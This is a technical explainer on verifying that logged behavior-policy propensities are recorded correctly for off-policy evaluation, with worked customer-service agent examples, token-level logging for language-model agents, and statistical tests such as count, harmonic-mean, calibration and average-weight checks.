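# Checking That Logged Behavior-Policy Propensities Were Recorded Correctly

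## What a logged propensity is and what a wrong one does to an estimate

Off-policy evaluation is a family of statistical methods that use the recorded decisions of one decision-making system to estimate how another would perform. Its older uses are in medicine, web search and advertising. Researchers now also apply it to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions such as running code, searching a website or handing a case to a person. It lets them evaluate a new agent without running it, which is useful because live runs cost money and can have irreversible side effects, as Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*.

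One large group of these methods reweights the logged outcomes. It works only if the logging system chose its actions partly at random and the log stores the probability with which it chose each one. That probability is the action's propensity. A wrong propensity generally makes the estimate wrong too, often without making it look odd.

### The log and the two policies

Suppose a customer-service agent randomly chooses whether to answer a request, look something up first, or escalate it to a human. Each line of its log records the context $x$ (here, the request and any other information the agent had), the action $a$, the propensity $p$ and the outcome $r$. *Control Variate Diagnostics for Detecting Problems in Logged Bandit Feedback* (London and Joachims, 2022) uses the same format. Let $r$ be 1 if the case ended in failure and 0 if it did not, so that an average of $r$ is a failure rate.

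The behavior policy is the system that chose the logged actions. The target policy, $\pi$, is the one whose failure rate we want to know, and $\pi(a \mid x)$ is the probability that it would choose action $a$ in context $x$. The target policy might be "always escalate", a rule that a manager proposes for a sensitive product.

London and Joachims treat the behavior policy as the entire system responsible for selecting an action, including any filter that overrides the model's choice. The recorded propensity $p$ is the probability recorded in the log, and the executed propensity $q$ is the probability with which the whole system drew that action in that context. The record is correct when $p = q$. Saco (2026), in *Fixed-Horizon Self-Normalized Inference for Adaptive Experiments via Martingale AIPW/DML with Logged Propensities*, explicitly assumes that the logged probability equals the one passed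 to the device that did the randomizing.

The support of the behavior policy in a given context is the set of actions it can choose there. If an agent never escalates refund requests, its logs contain no evidence about what escalation would have done to them. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, therefore require the behavior policy to give some probability to every action that the target policy might choose. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) shows that when this condition fails, the estimate falls short by the target policy's expected reward on the missing actions. If $r$ marks failures, this is the same as assuming that the missing actions never fail.

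Some agent logs fail this requirement before anyone checks their propensities. The logs behind *agent-risk* (2026), which assesses the risk of changes to AI agents, were not randomized. Liu and colleagues collected their data with greedy decoding, in which the model always emits its highest-scoring token.

### The estimator

Suppose that the behavior policy takes some action half as often as the target policy would. Counting each logged instance twice restores the proportion. The factor by which to count is the importance weight, $\pi(a \mid x)/p$, and the inverse-propensity estimator is the average of the weighted outcomes over the $n$ lines of the log:

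$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{p_i}\, r_i .$$

If the log records a propensity of 0.1 for escalation, then under the policy "always escalate" each escalated case gets a weight of 10 and every other case gets a weight of 0. Each escalated case stands for itself and nine requests that the agent handled some other way.

To see why this works, fix a context and let $r(x,a)$ be the expected outcome of action $a$ in it. The expected value of one term of the average is

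$$\sum_a q(a \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{p(a \mid x)}\, r(x,a)$$

$$= \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, r(x,a) \quad \text{when } p = q .$$

The $q$ in the first line is the probability with which the behavior policy actually draws the action, which determines how often the action enters the log. The $p$ is the propensity recorded in the log. If the two are equal, they cancel, leaving the target policy's failure rate in that context. Averaging over contexts gives its overall failure rate. The method's great advantage over fitting a predictor of outcomes is that it doesn't require a model of which cases fail.

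### What is left when the two numbers differ

If $p$ and $q$ differ, the ratio $q/p$ stays in the sum. Subtracting the true failure rate gives the bias:

$$\text{bias} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\!\left[\, r(x,a)\left(\frac{q(a \mid x)}{p(a \mid x)} - 1\right)\right].$$

The bias is the target policy's expectation of $r(q/p - 1)$. London and Joachims state it in this form. *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) gives an earlier bias result for propensities that analysts estimate after the fact.

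In this numerical example, the customer-service agent has the same probabilities for every request, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Its executed propensities differ from the recorded ones because it sampled at a lower temperature than the one used to compute the recorded propensities.

| Action | Recorded $p$ | Executed $q$ | $q/p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.7 | 0.814 | 1.16 |
| Look up | 0.2 | 0.136 | 0.68 |
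| Escalate | 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.50 |

Suppose escalated cases fail 4% of the time and the log holds 10,000 requests. The agent escalated about 500 of them, and about 20 of those failed. An analyst who uses the recorded propensity gives each failure a weight of 10, so the estimated failure rate of "always escalate" is 20 × 10 / 10,000 = 2.0%, half the true rate. With the executed propensity, the weight would have been 20 and the estimate 4%.

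The same error biases other estimates in the opposite direction. Suppose answering straight away fails 3% of the time, which makes always answering safer than always escalating. The analyst instead estimates failure rates of 3.5% for answering and 2.0% for escalating, and so recommends the worse policy.

The formula also shows that the harm depends on the target policy. A wrong propensity for escalation does not affect the estimate for a policy that never escalates, so a log can be good enough to evaluate one policy and useless for another. Low propensities need the most care, because the estimator divides by them. Recording 0.71 for an executed 0.70 changes the weight by little more than 1%, while recording 0.02 for 0.01 halves it. Li, Chen and colleagues evaluated changes to a commercial search engine in this way in *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search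 Engines* (2014). They call verifying propensities one of the most critical steps in their experience, and note that the scores can be hard to get right even when the system is meant to choose uniformly.

Logging more data does not remove the bias caused by wrong propensities. Saco simulated an adaptive experiment with two treatments 1,000 times and estimated the treatment effect with inverse-propensity weights, first using the executed probabilities and then falsely assuming that every probability was 0.5. With 250 units, the nominal 95% intervals based on the false assumption contained the true effect in 43% of the runs. With 5,000 units they contained it in only 0.3%, because the extra data had narrowed the intervals around a wrong value, while the intervals based on the correct propensities contained it in 95.5%. A subtler error would do less damage at any given log size, but a systematic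 bias of any size remains as the interval narrows.

The wrong intervals were also narrower, with an average length of 0.23 against 0.37 at 5,000 units. A propensity of 0.5 caps every inverse propensity at 2, whereas the executed probabilities in that simulation went down to 0.05, which allowed values up to 20. The customer-service log has the same flaw, with a weight of 10 where it should be 20. Analysts sometimes overstate small propensities on purpose. Li and colleagues describe setting a floor under them, which adds a little bias but greatly reduces variance. This is reasonable if the analyst knows the true propensity, but otherwise the narrow interval is misleading and should not reassure a reviewer.

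Doubly robust estimation reduces the error from wrong propensities by combining the weights with a model that predicts outcomes. Dudík and colleagues show that the result is unbiased if either the predictions or the propensities are accurate. When both are off, the bias is the expected product of the two errors under the target policy, $(\hat r - r)(1 - q/p)$, where $\hat r$ is the predicted outcome and $r$ is the actual one. If the model predicts that 3% of escalations fail, the combined estimate is 3.5%, which is closer to the true 4% than the 2.0% from weighting alone. The size of the improvement depends on the outcome model, which is likely to be poor for a rare action or a new kind of failure.

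### From tokens to trajectories

If the three-action agent is a language model, it assigns probabilities to tokens (words or fragments of words) rather than directly to actions such as "escalate". It produces text one token at a time, and each token has a probability given the context and the tokens before it. The probability of a whole string is the product of these probabilities, as Han and Hu (2026) set out in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*. Software usually stores probabilities as logarithms, so the product becomes a sum.

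Several output strings can lead to the same action. If the code that reads the model's output treats "escalate", "Escalate." and "hand over to a human" alike, the propensity of escalating is the sum of the probabilities of all strings the code treats as escalation. Liu and colleagues define this sum but call it intractable for a model with an open vocabulary. They score one standard string per action and say that the result is a proxy. A log that stores one string's probability as the action's propensity understates it. Treating the exact string as the action avoids the sum, provided that the numerator of the weight is the target policy's probability of that same string.

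The probability of a trajectory, one complete run of the agent, is also a product of the probabilities of the agent's choices and the environment's responses, such as which page loads or what the customer writes back. Given the same history and action, the environment's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio. The trajectory's weight is therefore the product of its steps' weights, and every step's error multiplies into it. In the running example, a trajectory with two escalations gets 1/4 of its proper weight, and one with five gets 1/32.

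Errors too small to notice in a single token can compound into a large error over a trajectory. Suppose the log overstates the log-probability of every token by 0.01, so that each recorded probability is about 1% too high. Over 500 tokens the errors sum to 5, and since $e^{5} \approx 148$, the importance weight is too small by a factor of about 148. If every trajectory were that long, a true failure rate of 4% would be estimated as 0.027%. The error grows this large because it has the same sign at every token. Independent errors of the same typical size, equally likely to be positive or negative, would typically sum to about 0.22 in magnitude over 500 tokens, which would change the weight by a factor of about 1.25.

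Such gaps can arise even when the logging code is correct. Han and Hu describe training systems in which one program generates text and another computes its probabilities for learning. Even with identical model parameters, the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token because they do the arithmetic differently. Han and Hu write that the accumulated ratio can span several orders of magnitude over long agent runs. Liu and colleagues measured log-ratios between target and behavior policy of up to 35 in either direction per trajectory. Their figures rest on proxy probabilities and mostly reflect a real difference between the policies, so they don't measure recording error. But when weights already vary this much, an extra factor of 148 from a recording error would not stand out.

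### Two kinds of check

A reviewer approving or rejecting a log cannot look up $q$ and has to work from the stored $p$, the actions that occurred and, sometimes, the saved model and its settings. One kind of check recalculates the propensity and compares the result with the stored number. The other compares the stored numbers with how often the actions occurred.

Recalculation can check a single line of the log and find an error of 0.01 in one token's probability, but it may repeat the original calculation's mistake. In the running example, a reviewer who reruns the saved model at the temperature assumed in the record will get 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which match the file. The values will also match if the model did choose escalation 10% of the time but a later filter blocked half of those choices, because the model's own probabilities were correct. Counting escalations reveals either error, because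 the recorded propensities imply about 1,000 in 10,000 requests and the log contains 500.

Counting works because the logged actions reflect every component that influenced them, including any the reviewer doesn't know about. The average-weight test is of the same kind. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016) notes the fact it relies on, which is that the expected importance weight is 1 for any new policy when the propensities are correct. Li and colleagues found simple frequency tests quite useful in practice but add that they detect only some data issues, and Saco says such comparisons cannot certify correct logging.

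Comparing action frequencies with logged propensities can miss errors for two reasons. First, frequencies are averages, so errors can cancel. Suppose half the requests concern refunds and the log records an escalation propensity of 0.1 throughout, but the agent really escalated refunds with probability 0.05 and everything else with probability 0.15. Escalations then make up 10% of the log, which matches the recorded propensity. But an analyst who estimates what would happen if the agent escalated every refund request still gets half the true failure rate for those cases. Splitting the counts by request type would reveal the error, if the reviewer thought to do it, while recalculating the propensities with the right settings would reveal it on the first refund request. Second, there may be too few observations of each action. In 40 requests, two escalations where the log implies four could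 easily be chance. An agent whose actions are 500 tokens of free text will hardly ever produce the same one twice, so there is no count of that action to compare with its logged propensity.

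## What to record and what to check in the record first

Counting and recalculation both depend on what the logging code stored. The code must store the probability used in the random draw, after every adjustment, including any temperature setting, top-p cut-off (which removes the least likely tokens) or minimum probability. Some violations of this rule, and many simpler faults, are visible in the log file before anyone runs a statistical test.

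### The probability that went into the draw

Saco calls this requirement logging integrity and states it for an experiment with two treatments. Write $A_t$ for the treatment of unit $t$ (1 or 0), $p_t$ for the logged probability that it is 1, and $\mathcal{G}_t$ for everything the platform knows just before the draw, including $p_t$ itself. Then

$$\Pr(A_t = 1 \mid \mathcal{G}_t) = p_t .$$

The platform first observes the unit, then computes and logs the probability, draws the treatment with that probability, and only then sees the outcome. What it learns from the outcome can affect only later units. Code that computes the propensity afterwards breaks this order and may get the wrong value even with the right formula, because the model, the settings or the customer's account data may have changed.

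Saco's audit includes confirming that any clipping happened at assignment time, because clipping only in the logging code produces the wrong weights. Suppose the model gives escalation a probability of 0.02 and the platform enforces a floor of 0.05. If the platform raises the probability before the draw, 0.05 is the correct entry. If the draw uses 0.02 and only the logging code applies the floor, every escalation gets a weight of 20 when it should get 50.

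Overrides break the rule in a different way, by changing the action but not the logged probability. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016) describe an example from Microsoft in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*. Editors of the MSN news site sometimes locked an article into place after the recommendation system had chosen another one. A typical system would log only the editors' article, so the logged probability would belong to the article the system chose, which nobody saw. To measure the effect, Agarwal and colleagues replaced 10% of the actions in the training part of a day's MSN data and trained a policy on the result. The policy's estimated performance on the training data differed from its performance on held-out data by a factor of 3.0, whereas with intact data the two stayed within 5% of each other. Training probably accounts for part of that gap, since a learning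 algorithm favors policies whose performance the faulty weights overstate. The error might be smaller for a target policy fixed in advance.

The estimate can still be well off. In the customer-service example, suppose a filter turns half of the 1,000 escalations into immediate answers, and the log keeps the original probability. Then 500 rows record "answer, 0.1" and get a weight of 10, although the whole system answers with probability 0.75. If answering fails 3% of the time, the estimated failure rate for "always answer" is 4.5%.

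The logging code can avoid this by pairing the final action with the whole system's probability of producing it, which is 0.75 for answering and 0.05 for escalating. Alternatively, it can pair the model's choice with the model's probability of making it and record the override in a separate field. Agarwal and colleagues take this approach, recording context, action and probability together at the moment of decision. An estimate from such a log applies to a new model with the old filter still in place, which may not be what the reviewer wants to know.

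Saco's Appendix E turns his assumptions into a protocol that pairs each stored item with a check. For every unit, the platform records the executed probability, the assignment, any clipping rule and details of the call to the random-number generator. It also records the agreed minimum probability and the lowest and highest probabilities that occurred, so an auditor can see whether any fell below the minimum. With more than two treatments, it logs the probability of each one. The rule for which units count towards the estimate must be fixed beforehand, or at least not depend on later outcomes. The platform also stores the training records of the models that predict outcomes and the sample size at which the analyst will report. Saco wrote the protocol for experiment platforms, and a language-model agent needs more fields because its "treatment" is a string of tokens that passes through several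 layers of software.

### Fields for a language-model agent

| Field | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|
| Request ID, step number and time | Find missing and duplicated rows |
| Exact rendered prompt, or its hash | Detect a changed system prompt or template; with the full prompt, recompute the probabilities |
| Token identifiers of prompt and output | Recompute the probability of the exact string that the model produced |
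| Log-probability of each output token | Find the token at which recorded and recomputed values part |
| Final action, its propensity and those of the alternatives | Compare propensities with action counts and run the average-weight test |
| Model and engine version | Load the same weights and software for recomputation |
| Decoding settings | Trace an error to temperature, top-k or top-p |
| Random seed | Repeat the original draw |
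| Every discarded attempt, with the reason | Work out how retries and filters changed the action's probability |

Token identifiers (the numbers a model uses to refer to its tokens) are worth recording along with the text, because the same text can correspond to different tokens. *No More Retokenization Drift*, from the developers of vLLM, a program for running language models, describes how converting tokens to text and back can produce different tokens for the same string. A probability recomputed from those tokens is for a sequence the model never sampled. vLLM can return the original identifiers for both the prompt and the response if the calling code requests them.

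The log also needs the exact prompt that the model read. An agent usually stores its conversation as a list of messages, which a chat template turns into a single string for the model. LMSYS (2026), a group that develops software for running models, warns that many engines reapply the template on every call, and that the tokens for an old message can then depend on the messages around it, so the list of messages is not enough. A hash, a short fingerprint of the prompt, can confirm that a reconstructed prompt is correct but can't restore a lost one. A pointer to a database entry is worse, because another process may update the entry. When Agarwal and colleagues simulated this fault by resetting the browsing history in 20% of their training rows, the training and test estimates differed by a factor of 1.2.

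The log should include discarded attempts because the scaffold's rule for discarding them is part of the behavior policy. If the scaffold queries the model again whenever it cannot parse the output, the model's probability for the accepted attempt generally differs from the behavior policy's probability for the action.

Existing formats do not guarantee any of this. The Agent Trajectory Interchange Format is a common file format for agent logs. In the version documented by the agent framework Harbor, log-probabilities and output token identifiers are optional. A validator for the format on PyPI lists rules on step numbers, timestamps and the matching of tool calls to results, but none on probabilities, so a file can pass without containing any propensities. Even a filled field can be ambiguous. The Rust documentation on Docs.rs defines the field as "Log probability assigned to each generated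 token", without specifying whether temperature and top-p had already been applied. The reviewer has to check the engine's documentation or code to find out.

Logs of hosted models may lack some fields. According to Microsoft's documentation for Agent-lightning, its software for training agents, OpenAI's public API returns log-probabilities but not token IDs.

### Checks that need no statistics

A probability cannot exceed one, so a log-probability cannot be positive. Rounding may produce a log-probability like 0.0000001, but 0.3 is an error, often a raw model score recorded in the wrong field. An action that was taken also cannot have had a propensity of zero, or a log-probability of minus infinity. If the record contains either value, the probability or the action was recorded incorrectly.

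Each output token should have exactly one log-probability. If an output has 500 tokens but only 499 values, the logging code may have left out the value for the end-of-turn token. It may instead have dropped the first value, in which case every later value is paired with the wrong token. The agent did not choose the tokens in text that a tool returned, so those tokens should have no propensity, and any values logged for them must not be included in the action's total.

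Many engines also report the probabilities of a few alternative tokens at each position. These and the chosen token's probability, counted once, cannot sum to more than one. If the list includes every token the engine could have drawn, they must sum to exactly one, apart from rounding, and a lower sum can reveal a missing adjustment. Suppose the engine drew from the 20 most likely tokens and the log holds all 20 probabilities, which sum to 0.93. The engine rescales these probabilities to sum to one before it draws, so the logged values must come from before the rescaling. Each recorded propensity is then 7% too low.

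If the log stores a total log-probability for the whole output, it must equal the sum of the token log-probabilities. A common mistake is to store their average instead. For example, if 40 tokens have an average log-probability of −0.5, the correct total is −20, which is a probability of about 2 in a billion. Reading the average as the total would give a probability of 0.61.

Placeholders are harder to spot because they are valid values. A log-probability of exactly 0 means a probability of 1, which is correct when the agent had only one possible token, but a file full of zeros suggests greedy decoding or a default that was never overwritten. Listing the most frequent values in the propensity column can expose placeholders. Total log-probabilities for long free-text outputs should seldom repeat, so a number that recurs in thousands of rows probably didn't come from the model.

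Rounding can also distort small propensities. Stored to four decimal places, 0.00004 becomes zero and its weight becomes infinite, while 0.00006 becomes 0.0001 and loses 40% of its weight. The joint probability of a long output can be too small for the number format. If 500 tokens have an average log-probability of −0.5, their joint probability is about $10^{-109}$, which a 32-bit floating-point number can only represent as zero, though the same format can store the logarithm, −250.

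Failing any of these checks is strong evidence of a fault, and the only tolerance the reviewer needs is a small one for rounding. A log that passes them all may still be wrong, so a pass is much weaker evidence that the propensities are correct. For example, the propensities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in the customer-service log were computed at the wrong temperature, but they are positive, sum to one and repeat for a good reason.

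### Lost rows

Missing rows can make logged propensities wrong even if they were correct when the policy chose the actions. London and Joachims account for dropped records in the executed propensity, because an estimator uses only the actions that remain in the log.

Suppose the agent really does escalate with probability 0.1, and a fault in the handover code loses 30% of the escalation records and no others. The share of escalations in the surviving log is

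$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.7}{0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9} = \frac{0.07}{0.97} \approx 0.072 .$$

Of 10,000 requests, 9,700 remain, and 700 of them are escalations. If 4% of those escalations failed, the estimated failure rate for "always escalate" is 28 × 10 / 9,700, or 2.9%. Losing 30% of all rows at random would have left the share of escalations at 0.1 and only made the estimate less precise.

The damage can be larger when record loss depends on the outcome. If a crash both fails the case and erases its record, the log loses only the 40 failed escalations out of 1,000. Escalations still make up 9.6% of the file, which a frequency test can't distinguish from chance variation around 10%, but their estimated failure rate is zero.

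To find such gaps, the reviewer needs a count from outside the logging code, such as the web server's requests, the model provider's bill or the tickets in the human team's queue. In the first example, the queue would hold 1,000 escalations and the log only 700. The reviewer should compare records by request ID, not just totals, because 300 duplicated rows would hide 300 missing ones. The reviewer can then group the missing requests by hour, server and model version, and by action and outcome where the outside source shows them.

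The number of calls to the model should also equal the number of logged actions plus discarded attempts. If the engine served 10,800 calls and the log holds 10,000 actions and 500 discarded attempts, 300 calls are unaccounted for. Agarwal and colleagues found dropped data by replaying a live run from its records and looking for where the replay diverged from the original.

Late outcomes can cause the same bias. An escalated case may take days to close, so software that deletes rows without an outcome will delete mostly escalations. Agarwal and colleagues wait the same amount of time for every action's outcome, then fill in a default if none has arrived. In a log of failures, a default of "no failure" would hide those that appear late, so it is safer to keep the row and mark its outcome as missing.

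### Precision lost in storage

A log can be complete and still store its numbers too coarsely. *Common Pitfalls*, part of the documentation for verl-omni, a system that trains image-generating and other models, describes one such case. The image models build an image in steps, and the action at each step is a large set of randomly drawn numbers. The software correctly computed the log-probability of the draw in 32-bit precision, but then rounded the draw to a 16-bit format, bfloat16, before storing it. The trainer later recomputed the log-probability using these slightly different numbers.

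The symptom appeared before any weight update, when the ratio of recomputed to recorded probability should have been 1 but averaged about 0.99996. Every ratio far enough from 1 for the trainer to clip was too low. This may be because rounding tends to push a draw slightly away from the centre of its distribution, which lowers its log-probability. The verl-omni developers fixed the fault by storing the draws in 32 bits. In the mode that relies on the generator's recorded probabilities, this reduced a measure of the remaining mismatch only from about 3.6 to 3.3 parts in 100,000, and the developers attribute the rest to differences between the two programs' arithmetic.

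A text agent's actions can avoid this fault because token identifiers are whole numbers and should be stored as integers, but its log-probabilities can still be affected. Near −250, bfloat16 can represent only whole numbers, so a trajectory's total log-probability stored in that format can be off by up to 0.5. That error changes the importance weight by a factor of up to 1.65.

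## Testing the log against its own action frequencies: counts, calibration and the average weight

If the recorded propensities are correct, they predict how often each action occurs. Four tests based on this idea each average some quantity over the log and compare the result with the value that correct propensities imply.

All four have the same general form. Choose a function $f(x,a)$ of the context and the action before looking at which actions the agent took. If $p = q$, then in a large log

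$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i,a_i) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a p(a \mid x_i)\, f(x_i,a).$$

The left side uses the actions the agent took, while the right side averages over every action it could have taken, weighted by the recorded propensities. The tests differ only in the choice of $f$, which determines what data they need and which errors they can find.

| Test | Average over the log | Value if the record is correct | Recorded propensities needed |
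|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Share of rows with action $a^*$ | Average recorded propensity of $a^*$ | That of $a^*$, in every row |
| Harmonic mean | $1/p(a^*)$ in rows with $a^*$, $1/(1-p(a^*))$ in the others | 2 | That of $a^*$, in every row |
| Calibration in bins | Share of rows with $a^*$, among rows with similar $p(a^*)$ | Average recorded propensity of $a^*$ in those rows | That of $a^*$, in every row |
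| Average weight | $\pi(a \mid x)/p$ | 1 | That of the logged action only |

None of the tests uses outcomes, so a reviewer can run them before any case has closed and without knowing which policy the results will favor.

### Counting one action

The arithmetic mean test of Li and colleagues compares the number of times an action occurs with the sum of its recorded propensities over all rows, including those where the agent took a different action. Summing over only the 50 rows where the agent escalated, each with a recorded propensity of 0.1, would give 50 × 0.1 = 5, which is not the expected number of escalations.

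In 1,000 records of the running example, the logged propensities for escalating sum to 100, but the agent escalates only about 50 times. If the record were correct, the count would have a variance of $\sum p(1-p) = 90$ and a standard deviation of about 9.5, so the shortfall is 5.3 standard deviations. The chance of 50 or fewer escalations would be less than one in ten million.

Li and colleagues suggest judging the gap with a concentration inequality such as Hoeffding's, which holds at any sample size and doesn't assume a normal distribution. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a share differs from its expected value by $t$ or more is at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$. Here $t$ is 0.05 and the bound is 1.3%. This is far above the true probability because the inequality doesn't account for how little the counts of rare actions vary. To reach the significance level of three standard errors,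 a reviewer would need about 1,300 records with Hoeffding's inequality and about 320 with the normal approximation. The inequality is a safe choice for a large log, but a test based on it can miss a serious error in a small one.

### Averaging reciprocals

Li and colleagues' harmonic mean test rests on the identity

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{a = a^*\}}{p(a^* \mid x)} + \frac{\mathbf{1}\{a \neq a^*\}}{1 - p(a^* \mid x)}\right] = 2,$$

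where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. With a correct record, $a^*$ occurs with probability $p$ and contributes $1/p$, so the first term averages 1, and the second does so for the same reason. In the running example each escalation contributes 10 and every other row contributes 1.11. The average is 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1.11, or 1.56.

When the action has the same recorded propensity in every row, the average-weight test is the counting test rescaled. The average differs from 2 by $(q-p)(1-2p)/(p(1-p))$, and dividing this difference by its standard error gives the same 5.3 as before. The exception is a recorded propensity of 0.5, because every row then contributes exactly 2 whatever the agent did, and the log always passes. The test would therefore miss the fault that Saco simulated, in which a propensity of 0.5 was assumed for every unit.

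When propensities vary between contexts, the harmonic test can detect errors that the count misses. Suppose half the requests have a recorded escalation propensity of 0.02 and the other half 0.18, while the executed values are 0.01 and 0.19. The agent escalates 10% of all requests under either set of numbers, so the count matches. The harmonic average is 1.78, because the reciprocals give more influence to rows with small propensities, which are also the rows where an error does the most harm to an estimate.

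Li and colleagues ran both tests on about 15 million search impressions from one week in 2013, during which a search engine randomly varied which spelling corrections it used. They found no major problems. The tests had exposed faults in earlier rounds of data collection, which the team then fixed. The team also ran another selection policy live in the same week, and the estimates from the log closely matched its measured click rates, which is some independent evidence that the final propensities were sound. But the conditions were favorable. The probability of using each optional correction stayed between 0.1 and 0.9, so its reciprocal never exceeded 10, and few agent logs have both that property and millions of rows.

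### Calibration in probability bins

Saco proposes grouping rows by their recorded propensity. Let $A_t$ be 1 if unit $t$ received the treatment and 0 if not, and let $p_t$ be its recorded probability. For a range of probabilities $B$ that contains $N_B$ rows, the reviewer computes

$$\bar A_B = \frac{1}{N_B}\sum_{t:\,p_t \in B} A_t, \qquad \bar p_B = \frac{1}{N_B}\sum_{t:\,p_t \in B} p_t ,$$

and checks that the two are close. With more than two actions, the reviewer can repeat this for each one, setting $A_t$ to 1 whenever the agent took that action.

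Saco leaves the minimum bin size to the user and suggests merging bins that are too small. The right size depends on the propensity and on how large an error the check needs to detect. If the agent takes an action half as often as recorded, detecting this at three standard errors requires about 320 rows in a bin with propensities around 0.1 and about 3,600 rows in a bin with propensities around 0.01.

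In the example with propensities of 0.02 and 0.18, the lower bin would show escalation in 1% of rows, where the recorded propensity implies 2%. That gap reaches three standard errors at about 3,500 total records, compared with 4,500 for the harmonic test. The bins also show where the error is. In the customer-service log, they would show that the two small propensities are too high and the large one is too low, which can help identify the cause.

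Binning by recorded propensity separates only rows whose recorded propensities differ. In the earlier refund example, the log has 0.1 throughout, so all the rows fall into one bin and the reviewer also has to split them by request type. The same happens with a column filled with a placeholder, where calibration reduces to a single count.

The test can still be used when the steps of a trajectory depend on each other, or when the agent learns while logging, so that later propensities depend on earlier draws. If the record is correct, the difference $A_t - p_t$ has an expected value of zero given everything that happened before the draw, which makes the differences a martingale difference sequence. They are then uncorrelated even though the actions are not, and their variances add as they would for independent rows. Saco recommends basing formal tests on the theory of martingale differences.

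A reviewer who tests a growing log every day and rejects it at the first failure will reject many correct logs. Saco gives the same warning about his intervals for treatment effects, which are valid only at a sample size fixed in advance, and refers to other methods that stay valid under continuous monitoring.

### The average weight

The first three tests need the propensity of a given action in every row, including rows where the agent took a different action. Many logs store only the propensity of the action taken, and London and Joachims argue that the missing values can be difficult or impossible to recover later, because the behavior policy is often a chain of interdependent components. The set of available actions may also change from row to row. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* proposes the average-weight test for such a case, an advertising system that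 filled banners from a different pool of products for each user.

The reviewer chooses a target policy, computes the importance weight $\pi(a_i \mid x_i)/p_i$ of every row and takes the average. To see what this should equal, write out the expected weight when the agent draws actions with probability $q$:

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{p(a \mid x)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_a q(a \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{p(a \mid x)} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\!\left[\frac{q(a \mid x)}{p(a \mid x)}\right].$$

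The expected weight is the target policy's expectation of $q/p$. If the record is correct and the behavior policy can choose every action that the target policy might choose, $q/p$ is 1 everywhere, so the expected weight is also 1. This expectation is the earlier bias formula with every outcome set to 1. If every case failed, the estimator would return the average weight as the failure rate, which should be 100% for any policy.

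A target policy that always picks the same action isolates the ratio for that action.

| Target policy | Weight when the action occurs | Expected average weight | Records for a gap of three standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 1.43 | 1.16 | 145 |
| Always look up | 5 | 0.68 | 350 |
| Always escalate | 10 | 0.50 | 320 |
| Uniform | 0.48, 1.67 or 3.33 | 0.78 | 160 |

The policy that always escalates has an average weight of 0.50 because about 50 rows in 1,000 get a weight of 10 and the rest get 0. This average equals the escalation count divided by its expected value, so with a constant propensity this test also repeats the count. The uniform target policy chooses each action with probability 1/3, so its expected average weight is the mean of this ratio across the three actions, 0.78.

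The last column is calculated from the spread of the weights when the record is correct. For the uniform target their standard deviation is 0.91, so with 160 records the standard error is 0.07 and the gap of 0.22 is three times as large. With that many records, the test has an even chance of rejecting the log, since the sample average is as likely to fall above its expected value as below it. For a 90% chance, the reviewer needs about 280 records. The largest error in the table, the halved propensity of escalation, takes twice as many records to find as the 16% error for answering, because the weights of rare actions vary much more.

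### Choosing the target policy

The choice of target policy determines which errors the test can find. The recorded policy itself is the worst choice, because if $\pi(a \mid x) = p$ in every row, every weight is exactly 1 and so is the average, whatever the agent did. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* includes this case in a series of targets that follow the recorded policy part of the time and choose at random otherwise. The average it reports for this case, 1.000 with an error margin of 0.000, would be the same for any log.

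Mixing the recorded policy with another one doesn't make the test gentler or stricter either. If the uniform target gives a row the weight $w$, a target that is uniform a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time gives it $1 + \epsilon(w - 1)$. The gap from 1 and the standard error both shrink by the factor $\epsilon$, so their ratio stays the same. The published figures fit this. For banners with one product, the uniform target gave 0.982 with a 99% margin of 0.012, and the half-and-half mixture gave 0.991 with a margin of 0.006. A table of twelve such mixtures therefore contains the result of one test. (Both intervals miss 1, but rare, very large weights can cause that without any logging fault.)

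London and Joachims recommend two kinds of target, uniform and always-pick. Their uniform test rejects the log if a confidence interval around the average weight excludes 1. Their always-pick test computes such an interval for every action and rejects the log if any of them excludes 1.

They prove that the always-pick test works, given enough data, for a common fault in which a filter blocks some actions but the log keeps the propensities from before the filter. Suppose the filter blocks a set of $m$ actions in a fraction $\epsilon$ of contexts, and the system then chooses among the remaining actions in their original proportions. If $\kappa$ is the smallest recorded propensity, the expected average weight is

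- at most $1 - \epsilon$ for a target that always picks a blocked action, and
- at least $1 + \epsilon m/(1/\kappa - m)$ for a target that always picks one of the others.

If a filter blocks the customer-service agent from escalating 20% of requests, the average weight is 0.80 for a target policy that always escalates. It is 1.02 for always answering and for always looking up, because the true probabilities of those actions rise by a ninth in the affected requests. These errors partly cancel under a uniform target, which gives 0.95. Detecting the fault at three standard errors takes about 2,800 records with the uniform target, compared with 2,000 for always escalating. If the recorded propensities are uniform, the errors cancel completely because the uniform target is identical to the recorded policy.

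The uniform test cannot detect some kinds of override in any log. In the earlier case, a filter turned half of the escalations into immediate answers and the log kept the original propensity of 0.1. Always answering gives an average weight of 1.5 and always escalating gives 0.5, but the uniform target gives exactly 1. Its numerator is 1/3 for every action, so the weight depends only on the recorded propensity, which stayed the same when the filter changed the action. A reviewer who suspects overrides should not rely on the uniform target.

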